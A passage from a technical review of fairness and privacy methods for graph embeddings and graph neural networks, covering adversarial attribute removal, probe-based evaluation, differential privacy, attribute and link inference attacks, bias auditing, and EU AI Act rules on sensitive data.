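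A similar argument covers vectors that are only nearly invariant. Any prediction can double as a probe that assigns people with a positive prediction to group A and everyone else to group B. If the prediction is positive for a share r(A) of one group and r(B) of the other, this probe's average accuracy over the two groups, or balanced accuracy, is

(r(A) + 1 − r(B)) / 2 = 1/2 + (r(A) − r(B)) / 2.

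A parity gap of 10 points thus yields a probe with a balanced accuracy of 55%. So if no possible probe exceeds 55%, no prediction from the vectors can have a gap above 10 points. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes earlier work that formalises this connection. The bound depends on the best possible probe, which may be much more accurate than any probe researchers have tried.

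### What invariance leaves open

Predictions from invariant vectors can still have different error rates across groups. In the earlier careers-site example, 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B were qualified, and one rule showed the advertisement to 50 people in each group, choosing qualified people first. A vector with a single entry, 1 for people shown the advertisement and 0 for everyone else, is independent of the group. But predicting that everyone with a 1 is qualified misses 10 of the 60 qualified people in A and none of the 40 in B.

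Invariance also limits accuracy. Any prediction from an invariant vector is positive equally often in both groups, but the true rates here differ by 20 points, so the error rates in the two groups must average at least 10%.

Invariance to each of two attributes separately also does not protect groups defined by both. Suppose a network has equal numbers of Catholic women, Catholic men, Protestant women and Protestant men, and each person's vector has a single entry, which is 1 for Catholic women and Protestant men and 0 for everyone else. The vector is independent of gender and independent of religion. If the site shows a job advertisement to everyone with a 1, it reaches half of the women, half of the men and half of each religion, but no Protestant women. Bose and Hamilton acknowledge that their condition does not imply fairness to such subgroups.

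Anyone who knows a person's gender can infer their religion from the same vector without error. A company might undo the protection more simply by feeding first names or friend lists into the same model as the cleaned vectors. An attacker who still has the links can ignore the vectors and apply LINK to the friend lists.

### Adversarial training

According to Wang and colleagues, the most popular way to make graph embeddings less biased is adversarial training. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) used it on data without a graph, and Bose and Hamilton extended the approach to embeddings. They pass each person's original vector z through a filter f, a small neural network that produces a new vector. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the person's attribute a from the filtered vector. For one attribute, the loss is

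loss = link-prediction error + λ × log D(a, f(z)),

where D(a, f(z)) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the person's true attribute. Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the filter fixed, the discriminator's weights change so that it gives the true attributes a higher probability.
2. With the discriminator fixed, the filter and the embedding change so that the total loss falls. This requires good link predictions and a low probability for the true attribute.

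Bose and Hamilton updated the discriminator five times for every update of the embedding, because they found that fewer updates gave too weak a signal.

The weight λ determines how much the link-prediction error can rise in exchange for less leakage. If the discriminator gives a user's true gender a probability of 0.9, the logarithm of that probability is −0.11. At 0.5 it is −0.69. Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore reduces the leakage term of the loss by 0.59 × λ. At λ = 0.1, the total loss falls only if the link-prediction error rises by less than 0.059. At λ = 10, the error could rise by up to 5.9. The filter could push the probability below 0.5 by making women's vectors look like men's and men's look like women's, but the discriminator would then learn to reverse its answers, so training can settle only where the discriminator can do no better than chance.

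Bose and Hamilton show that the mutual information goes to zero as λ grows without limit, if both networks are large enough and the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round. A filter that gives everyone the same vector also reduces the mutual information to zero, but its output would be useless. In practice λ is finite, so some information about the attribute may remain.

Bose and Hamilton let users choose which attributes the system should ignore. They train one filter per attribute and average the outputs of the chosen filters. The output of a gender filter could still reveal age, so each training step picks a random set of attributes and penalises the model if the average reveals any of them. With ten attributes, the same model can produce 1,024 versions of a user's vector. Bose and Hamilton note that women might request this protection more often than men, which could create new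 inequalities. If women did, a request would also be evidence of the user's gender.

### Results on films, facts and forums

The MovieLens data contain about a million film ratings by 6,040 users. Bose and Hamilton treated each rating as a link between a user and a film, trained the filters, then froze them and trained a new probe for each attribute. The table compares an adversary for one attribute with filters trained jointly for all three.

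| Attribute | Score | Untreated | Adversary for this attribute | Joint filters | Majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | AUC | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.511 | 0.500 |
| Age | Micro-F1 | 0.412 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| Occupation | Micro-F1 | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.126 |

After the treatment, this probe could barely predict gender. The predicted ratings of women and men for the same film also moved much closer together, so the treatment reduced a difference in outcomes as well as the leak. But the typical rating error (root mean squared error) rose from 0.865 to 1.01. Bose and Hamilton describe the loss of accuracy on MovieLens and Reddit as roughly 10%, but these figures give an increase in error of about 17%.

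The age scores show a weakness in the test. A probe can always reach 0.367 by predicting the most common age group for everyone, so a score of 0.313 means the probe generalised badly. It doesn't show that a better probe would also fail. Occupation could barely be predicted from the vectors even before the removal.

An adversary for occupation alone lowered the gender AUC from 0.712 to 0.551. Bose and Hamilton suggest that this happened because the attributes are correlated. Another possibility is that strong adversarial training damages the vectors in general, which would fit the rise in rating error.

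Removal failed on Freebase, a database of facts about people, films, awards and other things. The attributes treated as sensitive were three common type labels, such as whether something had been nominated for an award. A probe initially predicted them with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. Separate adversaries lowered this to between 0.81 and 0.82, while the mean rank of the correct answer in link prediction worsened from 285 to 320. The joint filters lowered the AUC to between 0.77 and 0.81 but worsened the mean rank to 542. An entity's type helps predict its links, so removing the type also makes link prediction less accurate.

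Bose and Hamilton linked about 366,000 Reddit users to the communities where they had commented in November 2017. They picked ten popular communities at random and tried to hide whether a user had commented in each, which resembles a request to ignore one particular friendship. They report that the new probe could hardly predict these attributes, and that it did only 0.025 better on combinations of attributes not used to train the filters. On Reddit, the joint filters removed less information about the attributes than separate adversaries did, the opposite of the result on MovieLens.

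None of these networks links people to other people. In a friendship network, the sensitive attribute applies to both ends of a link, and strong homophily makes it useful for predicting links, much as types are on Freebase. If 80% of friendships are between members of the same group and the groups are equal in size, invariant vectors must still give same-group and mixed pairs equal scores on average, so they can't use one of the best clues to who is friends with whom.

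*Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs* (Surma, Backes and Zhang, 2025) tested the filters on Pokec friendships and the basketball players' Twitter network. The filters made gender on Pokec and age among the players harder to read, but significantly reduced accuracy. Filtering was also one of only two methods that did not achieve low gaps in predictions between regions or nationalities. An adversarial method based on FairGNN reduced those gaps but hardly changed how well a probe could read gender or age, which it had not been trained to hide. A company that uses adversarial training to protect one attribute therefore can't assume that the training also protects others.

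### Learning from an estimated unbiased graph

Wang and colleagues take a different route, called Unbiased Graph Embedding (UGE). They imagine a network in which the sensitive attribute has had no influence on who is linked to whom, and try to learn the vectors that this network would produce. For each combination of attributes, such as two people from the same region, they estimate

R = (share of links with this combination) / (share of all pairs with this combination).

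They compute the same ratio from the non-sensitive attributes alone and divide it by R to get a weight for each link. In the example with two equal groups and 80% of links inside them, R is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for same-group pairs and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for mixed pairs. If there are no other attributes, same-group links get a weight of 0.625 and mixed links get 2.5. Each type then contributes half of the training loss, as it would without homophily.

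Wang and colleagues prove that the reweighted loss equals, on average, the loss on the imagined network. The proof assumes that the attribute influences links only through these ratios, which is not true under monophily. In the earlier example where half of each gender prefers female friends, every ratio is 1 and every weight stays at 1, so gender remains as easy to infer from the vectors as before.

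A second version of UGE adds a penalty when the average score of pairs with a given combination of sensitive attributes differs from the average without regard to those attributes. The table shows the micro-F1 of a logistic regression probe on Pokec friendships when the two versions are combined. The embedding method was node2vec for Pokec-n and, for Pokec-z, a graph attention network, which is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

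| Network | Attribute | Untreated | Fairwalk | Bose and Hamilton's method | UGE | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Region | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Pokec-z | Gender | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Pokec-n | Region | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Pokec-n | Gender | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

UGE removed much more information about region than the other methods did. At the same level of leakage, its vectors also usually predicted links better than those from Bose and Hamilton's method. The comparison somewhat favours UGE, because UGE removed one attribute at a time while Bose and Hamilton's method had to remove all three together.

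It is unclear how much information about region still leaks at the remaining score of 0.64. Dai and Wang's link counts imply that the larger region has about 64% of the users in Pokec-z and 71% in Pokec-n, so always guessing that region would score at least as well as the probe. But the probe scored only 0.50 on random vectors, which suggests that it was not simply guessing the larger region. In that case, 0.64 would be a real leak. Gender on Pokec-n could barely be predicted from node2vec vectors even before treatment, so there was almost nothing to remove.

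### Filtering what neighbours pass on

Recent methods change how graph neural networks average over friends. Lu and colleagues weaken links between two people in the same group if either has many friends or they have a friend in common. In each round, such a link has a 10% to 30% chance of being removed and otherwise keeps 70% to 90% of its weight.

In the toy network, every friendship within the two groups is part of a triangle, so the method would weaken all of them and leave only the one between Carla and Dan at full strength. Each weakened link has a 20% chance of being removed and otherwise keeps 80% of its weight, so it keeps 64% on average. In a network where 80% of links are within groups, weakening all of those links this way would lower their share of the total weight only to 72%, so most of the signal about the group would remain.

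During training, Lu and colleagues also penalise the difference between the groups' average predictions. They removed each part of the method in turn to find out which part matters. The table shows the statistical parity gap in percentage points.

| Dataset | Ordinary GCN | Full method | No penalty | No filtering | Random links filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 9.5 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
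| Pokec-n | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| German | 6.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Credit | 3.5 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Income | 14.7 | 3.4 | 21.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

Choosing which links to filter clearly helped only on the small NBA network. On Pokec-n, filtering links at random worked equally well. On the other three datasets, whose links join people with similar records, the gap was smaller without any filtering, and most of the reduction came from the penalty. The penalty acts only on predictions, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether a probe could still recover the attribute from the vectors.

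Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, correct the vectors themselves after each round of averaging. They shift everyone in a group by the same amount so that the groups' average vectors coincide:

new h(v) = h(v) + average of everyone − average of v's group.

In the toy network, the Spanish speakers are 20, 22 and 24 years old, and the others are 50, 52 and 54. The group averages are 22 and 52, and the overall average is 37. Adding 15 to each age in the first group and subtracting 15 from each age in the second gives 35, 37 and 39 in both, so nobody could use these values to tell the groups apart.

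On Pokec-z, this lowered the statistical parity gap from 5.2 to 0.7 points and accuracy from 67.6% to 67.2%. On Pokec-n, the gap fell from 6.6 to 0.2 points and accuracy from 67.7% to 67.3%. Shifting the vectors only once, at the end, would also equalise the averages, but Kariotakis and Konar show in a simplified case that the loss of accuracy then falls almost entirely on the minority.

Equal group averages do not guarantee invariance, because the groups can still differ in spread. Suppose the adjusted values were 36, 37 and 38 in one group and 27, 37 and 47 in the other. Both averages are 37, but a probe that measured each value's distance from 37 could identify four of the six people. Kariotakis and Konar therefore include the spread within each group, as well as the distance between averages, in their bounds on the gap. They also tested a penalty on this spread. In link prediction, the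 penalty brought the gap to zero only when it was strong enough to make the vectors nearly identical, and accuracy collapsed. They did not probe their vectors either, and they warn that a small measured gap does not prove that a deployed system is equitable.

*MAPPING* tries to catch such differences by reducing the distance covariance between the data and the attribute, a measure that is zero only if the two are independent. Before training the final network, it cleans the profile features and then prunes links. On the German credit data, which contain no friendships, it cut a GCN's gap between women and men from 31.4 to 4.5 points and lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.8%. The gap was 25.7 points without the feature stage and 5.9 without the link stage. Pruning links also did little to stop attackers from inferring gender.

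### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

Adversarial training can appear to succeed while the attribute remains readable. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to turn tweets into vectors that predict the tweets' sentiment or whether they mention another user. They used an adversary to try to remove the tweet author's race, gender or age from the vectors. They then froze the vectors and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, to predict the attribute. Each attribute had two equally common classes, so chance accuracy was 50%.

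| Task and attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender and age, adversarial training removed less than a quarter of the new classifier's accuracy above chance. The adversary's accuracy was close to 50% in every case, which on its own would have wrongly suggested that the attribute was gone. One likely reason for the difference is that the adversary has to learn from vectors that keep changing, while the new classifier trains on fixed ones. Larger adversaries, a heavier penalty and several adversaries at once each helped somewhat, but none removed the information completely.

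These vectors represented text, and graph embeddings could behave differently. Bose and Hamilton also avoided the most obvious mistake by training a new probe on frozen vectors. But their probe had the same architecture and capacity as the discriminator, so the filters had been trained to defeat that kind of classifier.

The result can depend heavily on the kind of probe. *FairSplit* (2026) splits image embeddings into a part meant to be free of the sensitive attribute and a part meant to contain it. A linear probe on the first part had a balanced accuracy of only 50% to 64%, but a neural network recovered the attribute in every setting. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), even logistic regression recovered a considerable amount of information after adversarial training. The paper suggests that the adversary may have been too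 limited, or that the attributes may correlate with what the model has to predict.

The second reason would apply even with a perfect adversary. On the careers site, an attacker could still guess a person's group with 60% accuracy from a vector that recorded only whether that person was qualified. No method can remove that leak without losing some of the information about who is qualified.

*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) searched for such leaks by fitting 225,000 models and doing 110,000 runs of automated machine learning, which tries many types of classifier and settings. It concluded that deterministic methods have serious trouble removing sensitive information unless they round their output to a limited set of values. Without rounding or randomness, a method can easily shrink a signal without deleting it. If a coordinate that was +0.53 for one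 group and −0.53 for the other becomes +0.00053 and −0.00053, a probe that penalises large weights may miss the difference, but one that first rescales every coordinate would identify everyone's group. Rounding to two decimals or adding enough random noise would destroy this signal.

### What a convincing test would include

A test of removal should use several new probes, including non-linear ones, and tune each as carefully as an attacker would. Researchers should also run the same probes on the untreated vectors, because if the probes can't predict the attribute there, their failure on the treated vectors isn't evidence that it was removed. Researchers could also add a weak artificial signal to the treated vectors to see how small a leak their probes can detect.

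The final score should be computed on many people, none of whom were used to train the filters or the probes. Bose and Hamilton scored their MovieLens probes on a tenth of the users, about 600 people. With so few people, the AUC has a standard error of at least 0.023, so their result of 0.511 is compatible with a true value of 0.55. If only 2% of users had a trait, the same test would include about 12 of them.

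The probes should have the same information as a real attacker or a later system. On a social platform, this includes profile fields, other attributes and the vectors of the user's friends. Testing combinations of attributes would expose cases like the one with the Protestant women. The results should include the majority baseline and show how the scores change as the attacker learns the attributes of more people.

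The tests on friendships described here do not meet this standard. Wang and colleagues relied on logistic regression, and Surma and colleagues relied on a similarly simple probe for attributes. Lu and colleagues measured only predictions, as did Kariotakis and Konar.

Even tests with better probes would show only what those probes could recover. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* points out that someone with a more powerful model than the one used to clean the data may recover the attribute, which makes it hard for an auditor to certify the data as safe. A company that releases its vectors can't withdraw them when a better probe appears. If it keeps them internal, it can repeat the test and retrain the embedding when a probe succeeds.

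## Differential privacy, and the conflict between hiding and auditing

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data, or one link, barely affects what an algorithm produces. Unlike the evidence from a failed probe, this guarantee holds against every attacker, including those using methods not yet invented. But an attacker may still be able to infer a sensitive attribute.

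Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Privacy Framework with Contractive GNN Layers for Multi-hop Aggregations*, use the standard definition. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one entry and any set S of outputs,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for failure. Algorithms usually meet the condition by adding random noise.

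Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that Ana and Ben are friends. If one friendship counts as one entry and δ is zero, seeing the output can raise that probability to at most 1.1% when ε is 0.1, 2.7% when ε is 1 and 60% when ε is 5. These limits assume that the friendship is independent of all the others. If Ana and Ben belong to a close circle, the output may reveal the circle and therefore the friendship.

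### Link-level and node-level protection

The two datasets differ in one link under link-level privacy, and in one person and all of that person's links under node-level privacy. Link-level budgets add up, so for someone with 50 friends, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per link weakens to ε = 5 for the whole friend list.

A weaker kind of protection covers the data attached to a person's links, but not the links themselves. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (Bobocea and Smith, 2026) shows how this can expose the links. Suppose a messaging platform trains a model to predict which users will talk to each other. An attacker could work out a user's contacts by asking the model about many pairs and ranking them by predicted probability, even if every message contained the same text.

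Node-level privacy is harder to achieve because one person can have thousands of links. Bobocea and Smith cap the number of links per person that can affect each training step, then add noise in proportion to the cap. They trained one model to classify Reddit comments, with users as nodes and comments as links. They set the cap at two links per user, although the most active user had 176. The model was about as accurate as one with the weaker protection, but training took about five hours instead of nine minutes. Because the model learned from the text of comments, this result doesn't show that node-private embeddings would work as well.

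Node-level privacy conflicts with the purpose of friendship embeddings. Ana's DeepWalk vector is useful because it is close to her friends' vectors. Node-level privacy would require the published vectors to look almost the same whoever her friends were, so hers could not show where she belongs in the network. Bobocea and Smith note that node-level privacy makes reliable link prediction from people's identities impossible. A company could instead train a GNN's shared weights with node-level privacy and apply the model to each user's real links. The guarantee would then cover the weights but not the resulting vectors.

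Publishing a whole network with node-level privacy also makes the data less accurate. *SoK* (2026), a review of such methods, explains that one of them must add many false links to make people indistinguishable.

### Why attribute inference survives

Link-level privacy can leave an attribute exposed even when it hides every individual friendship. Suppose Nadia hides her religion and has 20 friends, 16 of one religion and four of another. A platform publishes how many friends of each religion every user has, after adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 2. This gives a link-level ε of 1, because one friendship changes two published counts by one each. The noisy counts still show the correct majority among Nadia's friends about 99.5% of the time. If people tend to befriend others of their own religion, the majority religion is probably hers too.

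Some private GNNs work similarly. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) describes one called GAP, which adds noise to the combined data from each person's neighbours. The paper also found that link-level methods did not adequately protect the network's overall structure.

Node-level privacy would hide the majority among Nadia's friends, but not a pattern across the whole network. Suppose 100,000 people have a million friendships, 800,000 of them between people of the same religion, and the platform allows at most 100 friends per person. A researcher adds Laplace noise of scale 200 to each total and publishes both, which gives a node-level ε of 1. Readers can still calculate that about 80% of friendships are between people of the same religion, usually to within 0.1 percentage points. Removing Nadia and her friendships would change the true figure by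 less than 0.002 points.

If four of Nadia's friends publicly state one religion and a fifth states another, an attacker can combine this with the 80% figure to guess her religion. The guess would be the same if the researcher had never had her data, because it depends on what her friends disclose and on a pattern that about a million other links establish.

Node-level privacy does limit what the output can reveal about whether Nadia was in the dataset and who her friends are. If her friend list isn't available anywhere else, the attacker can't apply the pattern to her. But on most social platforms, the company and often other users can see at least part of that list.

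### The accuracy cost of a private GNN

CARIBOU, the method of Zheng and colleagues, adds noise after each round of averaging over neighbours. In earlier analyses, the privacy cost grew in proportion to the number of layers. CARIBOU's layers shrink differences between their inputs by a factor C below 1, so the effect of one link on an early layer fades. The same shrinkage contributes to over-smoothing. With K layers, the cost of the averaging is proportional to the smaller of K and

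(1 − C^K)(1 + C) / ((1 + C^K)(1 − C)).

For ten layers and a C of 0.5, this is about 3 instead of 10. The reduction depends on keeping the intermediate layers' vectors secret.

The table shows how accurately CARIBOU and two earlier private methods, GAP and DPDGC, classified Facebook users under link-level privacy. The figures are percentages from the best of three runs, so typical accuracy may be lower.

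| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 16 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARIBOU | 74.0 | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| GAP | 68.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| DPDGC | 60.6 | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| Neural network without links | – | – | 51.1 |

At an ε of 1, CARIBOU was 5 points less accurate than its own noiseless version and 12 points less accurate than the best model without privacy. It was the most accurate method at strict privacy budgets, but the least accurate of the three private GNNs at an ε of 16.

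Zheng and colleagues also tested two attacks that look for links. On the Facebook network, the noise lowered the first attack's AUC from 0.977 to 0.463, close to guessing. The attack did no better at an ε of 32, where the formula allows an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of about 80 trillion. Noise can therefore defeat a particular attack even when the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. The second attack was weak even without noise, which changed its AUC from 0.567 to 0.587. Neither attack targeted personal attributes.

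### Taipan on private graphs

Song and Palanisamy tested attribute inference under node-level privacy. They generated private versions of their four networks with PrivDPR, then ran Taipan, their attack that learns from a similar network whose attributes are visible. They also tested a fairness method that weakens the connection between the data and the sensitive attributes, which they call *MAPPING* in the text but label FairGNN in the results table. The table below shows the attack's average AUC and, for the unprotected networks, the range across three types of GNN.

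| Network | No protection | Private, ε = 0.1 | Private, ε = 10 | Fairness method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 0.77–0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Pokec-n | 0.71–0.77 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| German | 0.67–0.73 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Credit | 0.60–0.66 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

On Pokec-z, the attack still got every attribute right for 46% of users at an ε of 0.1, compared with 50% to 56% without protection. The fairness method protected the attributes less well than the privacy method on all four networks.

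Song and Palanisamy conclude that substantial leakage remains even under strict privacy. Their Pokec results support this, but their Credit results don't. Song and Palanisamy cite an F1 of 79.5% on Credit at an ε of 0.1, but guessing according to the frequency of each class gave an F1 of 72.3%. The AUC was also only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

On the Pokec networks, making the privacy budget 100 times larger hardly changed the AUC. Song and Palanisamy suggest that PrivDPR mostly removes links that matter little to the attack. The attack may instead have relied mainly on profile data, from which PrivDPR does not explicitly remove traces of the sensitive attributes. An attack on the profiles alone would help settle this, but Song and Palanisamy did not report one. The experiment shows that making the links private is not enough when the rest of the profile is available, but it does not measure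 how much the private links themselves revealed.

### Recovering links from private explanations

A company that must explain its model's decisions may reveal links by doing so. *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra, 2026) studies explanations that score how much each of a person's features contributed to a prediction. The company adds noise to the scores before releasing them. The attacker sees the noisy scores for half of the nodes and roughly knows the noise level. The attacker then reconstructs the links with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise step by step.

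At an ε of 5, the attack reached an AUC above 0.7 on five of seven networks. Its performance fell as the budget shrank and came close to chance only at an ε of about 0.1. Sahoo and colleagues recommend a budget of 0.5 or less. These results are consistent with the theory of differential privacy, because an ε of 5 allows the odds to rise by a factor of 148. If the ε of 5 applies to each explanation separately, the total budget may be larger, since one link can affect many people's explanations.

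Homophily affected which explanations leaked most. The table compares Grad, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to each of a node's own features, with GNNExplainer, which takes the node's neighbourhood into account. The figures are AUCs at an ε of 5. Links mostly join nodes with the same label in the first three networks and nodes with different labels in the last two.

| Network | Grad, GCN | GNNExplainer, GCN | Grad, GraphSAGE | GNNExplainer, GraphSAGE |
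|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| CiteSeer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| PubMed | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Chameleon | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Under homophily, GNNExplainer leaked at least as much as Grad with both GCN and GraphSAGE. Sahoo and colleagues say that Grad leaks more in strongly heterophilic networks, where links mostly join unlike nodes. On IMDB, this was true with GCN, but the two explainers leaked almost equally with GraphSAGE. Sahoo and colleagues therefore recommend Grad-type explanations for social networks with strong homophily. However, none of the seven networks is a friendship network, and the attack becomes impractical beyond about 1,000 nodes unless the attacker works on samples.

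### Why auditing needs the attribute

The safest way to keep users' religion private is never to collect it. But a company that doesn't know users' religion can't directly compare how its system treats members of different religions. Most methods for correcting bias need the attribute too. Adversarial removal, for example, trains a classifier to recognise the attribute being removed.

One possible solution is to ask a small sample of users which group they belong to. If 2% of users belong to a minority and 10,000 randomly chosen users answer, about 200 of them will be in the minority. If the system recommends about half of all users for a job, the margin of error for the statistical parity gap is about 7 percentage points, so a 5-point gap could easily go unnoticed. The equal opportunity gap would be even less certain, because it counts only qualified people. Users who agree to answer may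 also differ from those who refuse.

FairGNN needs few labels to train a fair model, which reduces the number of people who must disclose the sensitive attribute, but only because it infers the attribute for those who did not.

### Auditing with noisy labels

A company could instead ask all users for their group but let them add noise to their answers. In randomised response, each user reports their true group with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the other group otherwise. At an ε of 1, 73% of the answers are true, and any user can plausibly deny that their answer is true.

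With two groups of equal size, this noise shrinks a true gap of 10 points to 4.6 points on average. An auditor who knows the noise level can correct for it by dividing the measured gap by 0.46, but this also magnifies chance errors. The audit then needs nearly five times as many people to reach the same precision.

The method works much worse for small groups. If 2% of 100,000 users belong to a minority, about 1,460 members will truthfully report belonging to it, and about 26,400 other users will falsely report the same. Only 5% of the reported minority will be real members, and a 10-point gap between the groups will appear as less than half a point.

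Labels can be inferred from friendships or names without asking people any questions, but the errors are not random. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each. In each group, half the members have mostly in-group friends and half have mixed friends. A careers site shows an advertisement to 70% of the A members with mostly in-group friends, 30% of the B members with mostly in-group friends, and 50% of everyone with mixed friends. The true rates are 60% for A and 40% for B, a gap of 20 points.

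A classifier that correctly labels everyone whose friends are mostly in their own group, and guesses the rest at random, would be wrong for 25% of people. The rates in its two inferred groups would still be 60% and 40%. But an auditor who assumed that the errors were random would double the measured gap to correct for them, and report 40 points instead of 20. In a different network, the auditor could understate the gap. Auditors can't tell whether they are overstating or understating it without some true labels. Inferring labels also creates the sensitive record that users wanted to avoid.

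### A trusted auditor

Under another proposal, an independent auditor holds the sensitive attributes and the company holds the decisions. The auditor matches the two and reports only the rates for each group. Encryption methods called secure multi-party computation can calculate these rates without either side seeing the other's records. Users must still give their attributes to someone, and an auditor that stores them in readable form becomes a second organisation that can leak them.

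Group rates can also expose individuals. If a company requests the exact rate for each religion with and without Nadia's record, it may be able to work out her religion by seeing which rate changed. The auditor could prevent this with differential privacy. If the group sizes are public, an ε of 0.1 requires Laplace noise with a scale of 1 percentage point for a group of 1,000 people, but 20 points for a group of 50. Audits are therefore least informative for the smallest groups, whose members may also have the most to fear from exposure.

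An auditor who only reports rates can find a gap but can't correct it. Most of the debiasing methods need the attributes during training, so either the company would need to have them or the auditor would have to take part in every training run. Taking part in every run would be demanding on a platform like Snapchat, which produces new embeddings every day.

### Individual fairness can expose links

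He Zhang, Xingliang Yuan and Shirui Pan found in *Unraveling Privacy Risks of Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that improving individual fairness can make links easier to infer. Individual fairness requires a model to give similar people similar predictions, and researchers typically train for it by penalising differences between those predictions. The privacy risk can arise even though individual fairness doesn't need group labels and so seems to avoid the conflict between hiding and auditing.

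Under homophily, the model often treats friends as similar. Fairness training then pulls their predictions closer together, so an attacker can look for friends among pairs with nearly equal predictions. Suppose the difference between two people's predictions follows an exponential distribution, with an average of 0.10 for friends and 0.20 for strangers. Ranking pairs by how close their predictions are would identify friends with an AUC of 0.67. If fairness training lowered the averages to 0.05 and 0.18, the AUC would rise to 0.78.

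Zhang, Yuan and Pan propose reducing the risk by changing some links and reweighting training examples, and they report that this controls the leak with limited loss of performance. Individual fairness also leaves the original auditing problem unsolved, because a model can satisfy it and still have a large gap between groups whose members differ in the features the model uses.

### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

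EU law now lets companies audit with real attributes in limited cases. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special category data, such as religion or ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) reported on 1 July that the European Parliament and the Council had formally adopted the amendments, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms their publication. Separate proposed changes to the GDPR were not yet law in late October.

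According to Cuatrecasas, companies may use the permission only exceptionally and must meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit the reuse of the data.
- The company uses state-of-the-art security.
- It deletes the data after correcting the bias.

DLA Piper describes the safeguards as cumulative, so a company can't choose among them.

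The permission now also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, in both high-risk and other systems. A friend recommender could therefore qualify even if it isn't high-risk. The main obligations for high-risk systems will apply later. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

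The standard of necessity was contested. A Mondaq article reports that the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of making the Act workable but warned against weakening fundamental rights, and that the wider permission was among their main concerns. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that the proposal made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers. It considered this especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. According to another Mondaq article, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the final agreement reinstated the "strict necessity" requirement.

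That objection has merit, because allowing a company to look for bias doesn't make it look. But banning the use of sensitive data would also keep companies from finding out that their systems discriminate. The strict conditions reduce the risk of misuse, but the data could still be breached while a company holds it.

The deletion rule suits a one-off correction better than the repeated corrections a social platform may need. A company might correct its friend recommender, delete the data and find that new friendships bring the bias back after the next retraining. It would then have to obtain the attributes again to measure the bias. If some users withhold their religion, the company would still have to leave them out of the audit or infer what they chose not to disclose.
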